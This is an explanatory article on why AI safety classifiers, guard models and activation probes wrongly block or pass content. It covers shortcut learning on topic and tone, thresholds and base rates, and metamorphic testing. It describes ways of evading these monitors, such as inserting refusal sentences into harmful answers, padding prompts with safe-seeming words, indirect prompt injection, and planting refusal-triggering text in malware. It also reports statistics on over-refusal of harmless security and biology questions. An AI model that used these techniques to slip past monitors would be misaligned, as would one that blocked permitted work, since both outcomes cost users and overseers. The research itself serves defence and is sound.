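# How topical framing makes AI safety classifiers block or pass the wrong content

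## What safety classifiers do and how they err

A safety classifier is any component of an AI system that judges whether content is harmful. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use classifiers to keep people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks or fraud. Classifiers make two kinds of error. A wrongful block, or false positive, stops harmless content, and a wrongful pass, or false negative, lets harmful content through. Making a classifier stricter or more lenient to reduce one error usually increases the other. But both errors often happen because the classifier judges a text more by its subject, vocabulary or tone than by what it would help someone do. Such a classifier will block a harmless question on an alarming subject and pass a harmful one in mild language, and people have exploited both errors.

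### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how a famous computer worm of the 1980s spread from machine to machine. An input classifier checks the question first. The model then writes an answer or declines to. An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. If neither classifier flags anything, the student sees the answer with no sign that it was checked.

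*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) formalizes the simplest arrangement of a model and a safety classifier. The model produces an answer y to a request x with probability p(y|x). A second model reads both and assigns a label s, where 1 means safe and 0 means unsafe, with probability p(s|x,y). The user receives y if s = 1 and a fixed refusal if s = 0. Because the refusal is always the same, a user who receives it cannot tell whether the classifier caught a dangerous answer or mislabeled a good one.

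Commercial pipelines have more layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse some requests, backed by a two-tier monitor. The first tier is a fast topical classifier that determines only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. In higher-risk uses, additional classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. When they detect a pattern that tends to precede harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines the text, then either resumes the output or stops it permanently.

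This design deliberately filters by subject first. That saves a great deal of computation, but it also means the second tier's mistakes affect only people whose questions the first tier flags. The student's worm question goes to the safety reasoner, while a question about the French Revolution does not. Harmful content that the first tier fails to recognize as on topic also never reaches the reasoner.

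Refusal is the oldest response to a flagged request. Some systems instead use fallback, which sends the request to a weaker or more restricted model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes this process for its Claude Fable line. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to the weaker model. Anthropic blocks a few kinds of request without fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Flags can also accumulate against an account. OpenAI may escalate accounts that cross its risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. Consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban.

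### What each kind of classifier reads

A guard model is a separate language model that can label either a request or a response as safe or unsafe. In the standard design, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), it reads the full conversation and generates the verdict as its next word. The verdict on a response depends on whether it complies with a harmful request or refuses it, so a refusal should be labeled safe even when the request is harmful.

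Some guard models return more than one label. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion for the guards it was tested against. It labels safety, refusal, 14 categories of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak, meaning an attempt to get a model past its safeguards. Fixed rules then merge the labels. If the model assigns a prompt to any harm category, the prompt counts as unsafe even if its safe-or-unsafe label was safe. Such a rule can only add flags, so it catches more harm, and any mistakes it introduces are wrongful blocks.

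Classifiers can also err because they see only part of an exchange. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this system passed some answers that looked harmful only alongside the request. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer in the context of the question. Red-teamers, people hired to break the system, found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate is roughly half the old one, but the counts are too small for the exact factor to be reliable. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run.

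An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the protected model's internal activations rather than text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form, which multiplies each token's activation vector at one middle layer by a learned vector of weights, averages the results over all tokens, adds a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The paper's better probes replace the plain average, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average over a very long prompt.

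Probes are popular because they need little extra computation, since the protected model has already computed the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small external guard. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) estimates that a probe uses around a million times less computation than a separate language-model monitor. Probes also make somewhat different mistakes. On red-team conversations, the Anthropic probe's scores agreed less with those of external classifiers than two external classifiers agreed with each other, and averaging a probe with a guard model worked better than using either alone. But subject matter can still sway a probe. The same Anthropic probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

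The third kind of safety classifier is the protected model itself. Its refusals are part of its answers and depend on everything in its context, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or search results. OpenAI tests this layer separately from the monitors. In OpenAI's biology evaluation, GPT-6 Astra handled 99.8% of severe prompts safely, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign prompts answered without over-refusing fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from the classifiers so that the layers will not all fail on the same cases.

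### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Most guard models and probes can produce a score, a number that rises with the apparent likelihood of harm. The classifier flags content that scores above a threshold, which developers choose in different ways. Zaratiana and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.5 for the harm and jailbreak labels. Cunningham and colleagues based theirs on how often users would be refused, picking the value at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade with two thresholds. A probe passes content that scores below the lower one, flags content that scores above the higher one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a full language model.

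Recall is the share of harmful content that a classifier flags, and the rest is wrongly passed. The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both rates, and neither means much by itself. For example, OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models reports an early recall of 93.5% on key prompts from red-teamers attempting a new set of biological test tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without the false positive rate, because a classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%.

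Existing guards differ widely on these measures. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on the same material. On cybersecurity content, recall ranged from 0.4% for one of OpenAI's moderation services to 90.2% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model set up as a guard. As a group, the guards were more prone to missing harm than to raising false alarms. Several commercial guards, such as Microsoft's and Amazon's, provide no explicit score, so an outside tester can see the verdict but not how close it was.

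Even a classifier with good rates can be wrong most of the time it fires, because harmful requests are rare. Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Of 10,890 flags in all, 900 are right, or about 8%. In general, if h is the fraction of requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

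rh / (rh + f(1 − h)).

When h is small, nearly everything depends on f. Holding recall at 90% in the same million requests gives:

| False positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.05% | 900 | about 500 | 64% |

If only 100 of the million were harmful, fewer than one in a hundred of the 1% classifier's flags would be correct. Nobody knows the harmful fraction for a given service very precisely, so the table is best read as showing how much the share of correct flags depends on that fraction.

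Because attacks are so uncommon, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose thresholds for their cyber probes. The rarity of attacks also makes cascades appealing. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Cunningham and colleagues had a probe escalate about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. It was acceptable for the probe to be wrong about almost everything it flagged, because each mistake only led to a second check. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so the false positive rate is at most about that level, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the 500 refusals were correct.

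An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier of cyberattack requests. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, but 14.09% of harmless security questions that experts had picked for their resemblance to attacks, such as requests to explain a historical breach. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 6.71% of those questions, but it missed 16.01% of short attack prompts, compared with 8.58% for Flash. Not every question from real security staff resembles an attack, so their false-alarm rate with Flash should be lower than 14.09%, but it could still be many times the rate for other users.

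Outside testing of whole pipelines shows the same trade-off. According to OpenAI, the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99%. Wrongful passes therefore fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%, while wrongful blocks rose from 1% to 4.7%.

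Some wrongful blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of content that the company blocks even though it is very likely benign, because it considers missing harmful biology content potentially catastrophic. Users are still blocked from benign content, but the classifier is working as intended, so the remedy is a change of policy rather than a better classifier.

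### Framing cues and the people who supply them

A framing cue is wording that changes the apparent subject, tone, purpose or speaker of a text without changing what the text asks for or does. For example, several people might ask why iron rusts faster in salt water than in fresh: a novelist writing about a detective who examines a wreck, a teacher preparing a worksheet, and a reporter covering a corroded bridge. The answer is the same each time. Cues can make a text seem more or less harmful. If the detective story becomes a thriller about sabotage, the request will contain menacing vocabulary, though it still asks about rust. A classifier that tracked only harm would return the same verdict on all of these requests. Real classifiers often do not, because subject and tone usually correlated with harm in the examples they learned from.

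Most people who supply cues aren't trying to influence the classifier. A novelist, for example, mentions a novel because they are writing one. But three different parties can supply text to a classifier, and they stand to gain from different errors.

Someone who wants harmful help benefits when a classifier wrongly passes their request, so they have a reason to make it sound like coursework, fiction or professional duty. A wrongful block normally doesn't benefit the requester. An honest requester loses time or gets a worse answer from a weaker model, and may respond by adding reassuring context. A dishonest requester would add the same kind of context, so the two can be hard to tell apart from the text alone.

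A third party can supply cues without using the chatbot, by writing an email, web page or shared-document comment that later becomes part of another person's request. Anthropic tells its users that its checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, connected services, search results and files, so "a block can be triggered by content you didn't ...". An outsider might want a classifier to wrongly pass hostile instructions so that they reach the model unnoticed, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted this attack 99.79% of the time. An outsider might also want a wrongful block, which cuts the user off from the assistant or the document. A model's resistance to injection doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a separate classifier can flag the planted text even if the model doesn't obey it.

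When a security analyst asks an AI system whether a program is malicious, the person who wrote the program has a direct stake in the answer. A wrongful pass gets the program labelled harmless, and a wrongful block can help the writer nearly as much. The writer can plant refusal-triggering text, which makes an AI system refuse to process the material around it, so that the analyst gets no verdict. The safeguard against misuse has then stopped an analyst who was trying to prevent misuse, and the program goes unexamined unless someone checks it by other means.

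## Why topic and tone come to stand in for harm

People who plant text to sway a classifier depend on it responding to something other than harm, and most classifiers do because of how they learn. Developers train a guard model or an activation probe on examples labeled safe or unsafe, and the training rewards any feature that separates the two groups. In most collections of examples, subject, vocabulary and tone go along with harm, and they are much easier to detect than harm itself, which depends on what someone could do with an answer. Such a feature becomes a shortcut when the classifier relies on it.

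Shortcuts turn up throughout machine learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions. They give the example of an image classifier that recognized cows on grass but not in unusual places such as a beach. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared in two of the corners and moons in the other two. The network learned the corners rather than the shapes. Position and shape both fit the training data, so nothing in the data favored shape, the intended rule.

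### Why ordinary tests miss a shortcut

Suppose a cue, such as military vocabulary, appears in 90% of the harmful training examples and 10% of the harmless ones. A classifier that relies only on the cue gets 90% of each group right, so it scores 90% on any test drawn from the same source. But it passes every harmful text without the cue and blocks every harmless text with it. These texts make up only a tenth of the test, so the overall score is still high.

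The same classifier would do far worse on live traffic, where harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, offers an intuitive explanation of why training settles on such cues. Simple features are quicker to learn than intent, and once they account for most of the labels, little error remains to drive further learning. In standard training, each example pulls on the classifier in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, all scored 0.5 at the start, the harmful examples together pull toward detecting harm with a strength of 50. Once the classifier has learned a cue found in 90 of the harmful examples, those 90 score 0.9 and pull with a strength of only 0.1 each. The other 10 score 0.1 and pull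 with a strength of 0.9 each. The total pull toward detecting harm is now 18, nearly two-thirds less than at the start.

### How one cue causes both errors

Real classifiers usually learn something about harm as well as the cue. Let harm and cue each equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, and suppose a classifier computes the log-odds of "unsafe" (the logarithm of the odds) as

−3 + 2 × harm + 4 × cue.

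A log-odds of L corresponds to a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), which gives four cases:

| Text | Log-odds | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no cue | −3 | 0.05 | Correct pass |
| Harmful, no cue | −1 | 0.27 | Wrongful pass |
| Harmless, with cue | 1 | 0.73 | Wrongful block |
| Harmful, with cue | 3 | 0.95 | Correct block |

Harm raises this classifier's score whether or not the cue is present, but the cue counts for twice as much. A harmless text with the cue therefore scores higher than a harmful text without it, so no threshold can classify both correctly. At 0.2 the classifier catches all the harmful texts but still blocks the harmless ones with the cue. At 0.8 it blocks no harmless texts but still passes the harmful ones without the cue. The developer would have to change the weights to get both groups right. If harm had a weight of 4 and the cue a weight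 of 2, harmful texts without the cue would score higher than harmless texts with it, and a threshold of 0.5 would classify every text correctly.

AUROC, a common summary statistic, would hardly reflect the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the 90% and 10% frequencies above, the classifier misorders a pair only when the harmful text lacks the cue and the harmless text has it. This happens in 10% × 10% = 1% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99.

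### Words that count as evidence

Researchers found this problem in toxicity classifiers well before chatbots were common. For *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements, such as a man saying he was gay. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing the word were toxic. The rate in Dixon's general test set was 9.6%.

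To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity words most skewed toward toxic comments. A measure of how much the false positive rate varied between identity words fell by 29%, and overall accuracy barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce that measure. More data can therefore weaken a shortcut, provided the developers know which cue to balance.

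Guard models for chatbots have inherited the problem in a less obvious form. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that predict the labels in guards' training data. They scored each word w against each label y by

p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) ),

which is large when a word is common and its presence makes the label much more likely. In the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model, safe prompts were typically questions and harmful ones typically commands. Ordinary question words had therefore become some of the strongest signs of safety.

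The researchers then strung harm-associated words together at random. The strings were meaningless, so a guard should have passed them, but WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally blocked more of them as the number of these words grew. The researchers also added safe-associated words to 683 harmful benchmark prompts. NemoGuard passed up to 135 of these prompts and WildGuard up to 20, compared with the roughly 40 and 5 implied by their normal recall on that benchmark. These tests show that the guards respond to the words, but not how often that matters in practice, because people rarely type random word lists to a chatbot.

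The benchmark results are more realistic but harder to interpret. The harmless prompts in the JailbreakBench test set use vocabulary similar to WildGuard's harmful training examples, and only 68.8% of the prompts WildGuard flagged there were harmful. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble WildGuard's safe training examples, 98.4% of flagged prompts were harmful. The share of harmful prompts in each test set also affects these percentages, so vocabulary may not explain the whole gap.

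Tasawong and colleagues tried to remove WildGuard's reliance on keywords without retraining it. They shuffled each prompt's words, which destroys the meaning but keeps the keywords, and ran WildGuard on the result. They then subtracted a fraction of that output from the original verdict. At full strength, the correction for harm-associated words raised the share of flags that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words had the opposite effect. In the four-case example, deleting the cue would fix the ranking because the remaining harm term is always accurate. WildGuard detects harm much less accurately, and some of its correct verdicts had depended on the keywords.

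Classifiers pick up on more than single words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) predicted models' refusals of cybersecurity defenders much better from a prompt's general meaning (AUROC 0.827) than from keywords (0.572), which suggests that the cue is subject area. Explicitness can also be a cue, since the guards in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) flagged fewer of the same requests when the wording was milder.

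### Refusals as a sign of safety

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of a single shortcut, examines guards that check a model's answers. Such a guard should label a genuine refusal safe, so refusal language is usually good evidence that an answer is safe. But an answer can contain a refusal and still give harmful help. The study found almost no answers of this kind in two widely used training sets. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled harmless, and in GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 were labeled harmful. This is probably because developers often generate the safe answers with models trained to refuse and the harmful ones with models that lack such training.

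To test whether guards relied on this pattern, Feng and colleagues inserted a refusal sentence into harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences on each answer and counted how often at least one changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. They did the same with three neutral sentences. The table shows the results for sentences placed at the start of the answer, as a share of 282 harmful answers. The last column shows the refusal results after the repair described below.

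| Guard model | Refusal sentences | Neutral sentences | Refusal sentences after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% | Not repaired |
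| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | Not repaired |

WildGuard caught only 67.4% of the harmful answers to begin with, so the refusal sentences undid more than half of its detections. WildGuard and the GuardReasoner models, which were trained on the two lopsided datasets, did worst as a group. The Nemotron guards were trained on data with more varied safe answers, including ones that explain a danger or offer other help, and a refusal affected them little more than a neutral sentence did. This fits the diagnosis, but the guards differ in other ways, so it doesn't prove that the training data caused the gap.

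The larger versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard look only slightly vulnerable here, with rates about two percentage points higher than with the neutral sentences. But on a second test set, with the sentence at a different position, Llama Guard 3's rate reached 23.9% for the larger version and 39.1% for the smaller one. The paper gives no neutral comparison for that position, so some of those changes might have happened with any added sentence.

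A refusal sentence often led a guard to label a harmful answer harmless even though the guard still classified the answer as compliance, so misclassifying the whole answer as a refusal can't explain all of these errors. Five of the guards label refusals as well as harm. When a refusal sentence changed the harm verdict, the refusal label also changed in only 18.6% to 65.5% of cases, depending on the guard.

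This partial separation suggested that the shortcut might be removable without damaging the recognition of real refusals. An earlier paper, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), had traced a shortcut in classifiers of movie reviews, which judged a film partly by its actors' names, to particular attention heads and switched those off. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information between words. Feng and colleagues took a similar approach to guards, adapting a method called SafeSeek. It covered both attention heads and individual neurons and had these steps:

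1. They froze the guard's weights and gave each head and neuron an on-off switch.
2. They collected up to 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had fooled the guard, plus 150 ordinary answers.
3. They trained the switches to divide the network in two. The part left on had to reproduce the guard's correct verdicts, and the part switched off had to reproduce its mistakes. A penalty kept the second part small.
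4. They permanently disabled the second part, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

Across the seven repaired guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, a 79% reduction. The repair also worked at positions in the answer that it had not been trained on, and it reduced failures by about as much on two other datasets. The repaired guards need no extra compute to run.

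The published figures imply that all seven guards blocked more harmless answers after the repair, with the average rising from about 52 to 81 out of 1,406. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, the number roughly doubled, from 79 to 168. The paper's averages obscure this increase. Mean F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, hardly changed on the main test, but recall rose by five points, so the share of correct flags must have fallen. Some of the improvement may therefore come from guards becoming quicker to flag, though that could hardly explain WildGuard's fall from 37.7% to 2.9%.

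The method also requires access to the guard's weights and a known cue to train against. With it, the smaller GuardReasoner still failed on 11.7% of harmful answers. All the tests used standard benchmarks, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect the variety of real use.

### Probes have the same weakness

Activation probes read a model's internal state rather than its text, but they can still respond to wording more than meaning. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data caught between 0% and 43.4% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful sets. On the familiar data, a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocuous but kept the grammar, the probes still flagged most of them. Rewording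 those harmless prompts removed most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words. Their harmful and harmless training prompts came from separate public collections that differ in style, so production probes trained on more carefully matched data may do better.

Matched data doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier Anthropic probe still raised false alarms over biological terms even though its training data included many harmless biology conversations. They trace this partly to how probes combine scores. Some probes give extra weight to the highest-scoring words to avoid missing short harmful passages, but this also means that a few alarming words can trigger a flag. In one case, a probe flagged a novelist who wanted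 names for fictional diseases.

A new probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring stretches of text, so that a single high score counts for less, and its training penalizes isolated high scores in harmless conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, it improved recall by 35.55% over strong earlier probes. All the probes still did worse on 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and translations, each containing a term associated with biological weapons. So did a fine-tuned language model, which suggests that the weakness isn't limited to probes. The new probe also flagged players asking for advice on a video game about spreading a disease.

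Researchers disagree about whether models represent harmful intent in a form a probe could use. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports that a simple linear rule separates harmful from harmless instructions in 12 small models and needs only 100 labeled examples of each kind to fit. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of such probes falls from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words are removed, which means the probes then usually rated harmful prompts as less harmful than harmless ones. A high AUROC alone doesn't show that a probe detects intent, since the flawed classifier in the four-case example had an AUROC of 0.99. A better test would use harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary.

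### A cue in the data may go unused

Both errors are especially clear in defenses against prompt injection. According to *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models trained to resist these attacks missed 73% to 86% of attacks that lacked the usual cues and refused 25% to 71% of harmless content. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding a single word or symbol typical of attacks could raise false refusals by up to 50%. In tests on legal contracts, *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) found that one guard detected 29 of 280 attacks, and 28 of those 29 came from a single family of instructions.

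But a given classifier does not necessarily use a cue that predicts the labels in a dataset. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, studied recorded actions of AI agents, which a guard must allow or block. A tag marking text from outside sources appeared in the records of all 352 unsafe actions but only 321 of the 868 safe ones, so a guard could plausibly use it as a shortcut. Rewriting the tag in 64 records, without changing the actions, lowered the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked as the guard by 8.33 percentage points. Replacing the names of the agent's tools with meaningless ones raised Haiku's blocking rate by 11.46 points. The same two edits changed GPT-5.6 Luna's rate by 0 and 1.04 points. Haiku still blocked every unsafe action, so in this test the cues affected only how often it blocked safe ones.

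If a classifier relies on a cue, developers can balance the training data, disable the components that carry the cue, or use consistency training, which teaches the classifier to give both texts in a matched pair the same verdict.

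## Testing whether a verdict survives a change of framing

Matched pairs can also measure how much a classifier depends on framing. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and they devised it for programs whose right answer is hard to know in advance. The tester changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then compares the two outputs. For example, a tester may not know the fastest route across a large city, but closing a road should never make the route planner return a faster one.

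People often disagree about whether a borderline request is harmful, but they can still agree that a question about rust deserves the same verdict in a letter as in a memo. This makes comparing verdicts across framings suitable for testing safety classifiers. If the two verdicts differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so a flip rate of f means at least f/2 of all verdicts are wrong. With 10 flips in 200 pairs, for example, at least 10 of the 400 verdicts are wrong, or 2.5%. The actual error rate can be higher, because both verdicts in a matching pair can be wrong.

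### Which changes should move a verdict

Some changes of wording should change the verdict. If someone asking about rust adds that they want a neighbor's stairs to collapse under him, an answer could help them injure him, and a classifier should become more likely to block it. Rewriting the original question as a scene from a novel adds no such intent, so the verdict should stay the same. It is harder to say whether a stated profession or purpose should change the verdict, because it is sometimes relevant and usually impossible to verify.

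A good test needs both changes that should alter the verdict and changes that shouldn't. A guard model that passed everything would have a flip rate of zero on changes that shouldn't alter the verdict, so only a change that should alter it would expose the problem.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran such a two-sided test on five language models that judge recorded actions of AI agents. They rewrote the safety policy the models apply and kept the recorded actions the same. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. Rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. The rewrite with the largest effect only moved the policy's exceptions to the front. For the largest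 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the meaning-preserving rewrites changed no more verdicts than ordinary inconsistency did.

In the paper's own figures, every model responded far more to a real change of policy than to a cosmetic one. That looks better than the paper's conclusion that the models react to both with comparable strength. But a few percent of verdicts still depended on the arrangement of the policy's clauses.

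### Early tests on toxic messages

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied metamorphic testing to the software that filters toxic messages on social media. They read 2,000 real messages, found 121 that the senders had apparently altered to get past a filter, and sorted the alterations into eleven types. Ten of these change the characters or words of the toxic message, for example by respelling or translating some of them. The eleventh surrounds the unchanged message with harmless text, so it is the only one that changes the framing. Each type gives a metamorphic relation in which the altered message is still toxic, so the filter should still catch it.

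The researchers applied these changes to messages that a filter had already caught and measured the share it then missed, which they called the error-finding rate. For the most damaging type of change, the rate reached 83.9% for Google's filter, 52.2% for Baidu's, 82.5% for Huawei's and 91.2% for an academic model. Surrounding a message with harmless text affected the filters unevenly. Google's missed 41.7% of abusive messages and 50% of pornographic ones, Baidu's missed between 8.5% and 42.4% depending on the category, and Huawei's missed none.

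Two annotators rated the toxicity of 1,100 altered messages at 4.51 out of 5 on average, so most of the misses were probably real errors. The researchers then retrained a model on 300 altered messages that had fooled it. Before retraining, the model misclassified between 12% and 81.4% of the altered messages in each test. Afterward, it misclassified between 0% and 5.9%, and its accuracy on the original test set fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. However, the new tests used the same kinds of alteration as the retraining. All 300 added messages were also toxic, so the model may have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of toxicity. Ruling that out would require testing it on harmless messages with odd spelling.

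Every test starts from a toxic message that the filter caught, so the error-finding rate counts only wrongful passes, and a filter that blocked everything would score a perfect 0%. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for speech, also started from toxic material. It applied 14 kinds of change to audio clips and found maximum error rates between 16.7% and 51.1% for five commercial products.

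### A protocol for matched pairs

A test that covers both errors can follow these steps:

1. Collect many unrelated requests, some harmful and some harmless, and write a second version of each with different framing. Change one thing at a time, such as tone or apparent subject. Include some changes that should move the verdict.
2. Have people who haven't seen the classifier's verdicts confirm that both versions ask for the same thing. Discard or rewrite the pairs that fail.
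3. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic before running any pairs, and leave it there.
4. Run some identical texts several times to see how often the verdict changes by itself.
5. Run the pairs, and count the flips separately for harmful and harmless requests and for each direction.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of metamorphic testing for language models, warns that even a misspelling or a paraphrase can accidentally change a text's meaning. The meaning check matters because a changed verdict may then be correct. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of policies on six points, such as scope and exceptions, and kept a pair only if all three found no difference on any point. About 97% of the rewrites passed the first time.

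*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* offers a good way to set the threshold. It set each classifier's threshold at the score that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, and kept it there however openly the test requests stated their aim. The results held when the study set thresholds on a second collection of ordinary conversations. Without a shared false-positive rate, one guard could appear steadier than another just because its threshold was so low that it blocked both versions of nearly every request.

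Repeated runs are necessary because language models can give different verdicts on identical text, even at settings meant to prevent this. In tests by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts on unchanged text and 7% to 9% after equivalent rewrites. The average difference was 1.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Without the repeated runs, the model would have looked like the least stable of the four smaller models.

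The direction of a flip determines what it costs:

| Request | From pass to block | From block to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Corrects a wrongful pass | Creates a wrongful pass |
| Harmless | Creates a wrongful block | Corrects a wrongful block |

A single flip rate combines all four. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that approve or block an AI agent's next action. When they translated users' requests into Swahili, a guard called ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts, the most of any guard in the study. But its false positive rate fell by 5.3 percentage points and its recall barely changed, so its verdicts were slightly better overall.

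### What such tests have found

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added a fixed passage before or after each of 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, left the original text unchanged, and compared the verdicts of eight automated judges. Seven were language models, including two guard models. An added refusal flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A claimed educational purpose flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's. No addition flipped more than 1.2% of the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is within that guard's ordinary inconsistency.

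The passages added to make refusals sound dangerous had much less effect. They flipped at most 2.3% of the language models' correct verdicts, so in this study framing mainly caused wrongful passes.

Because an added refusal or claim of purpose could count as new content, Zhou and colleagues report separately on passages that only changed the tone, for example by moralizing. These flipped 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, about a third as many as the passages that made claims. The grading instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, the added refusal flipped 1.7% of its verdicts instead of 19.9%.

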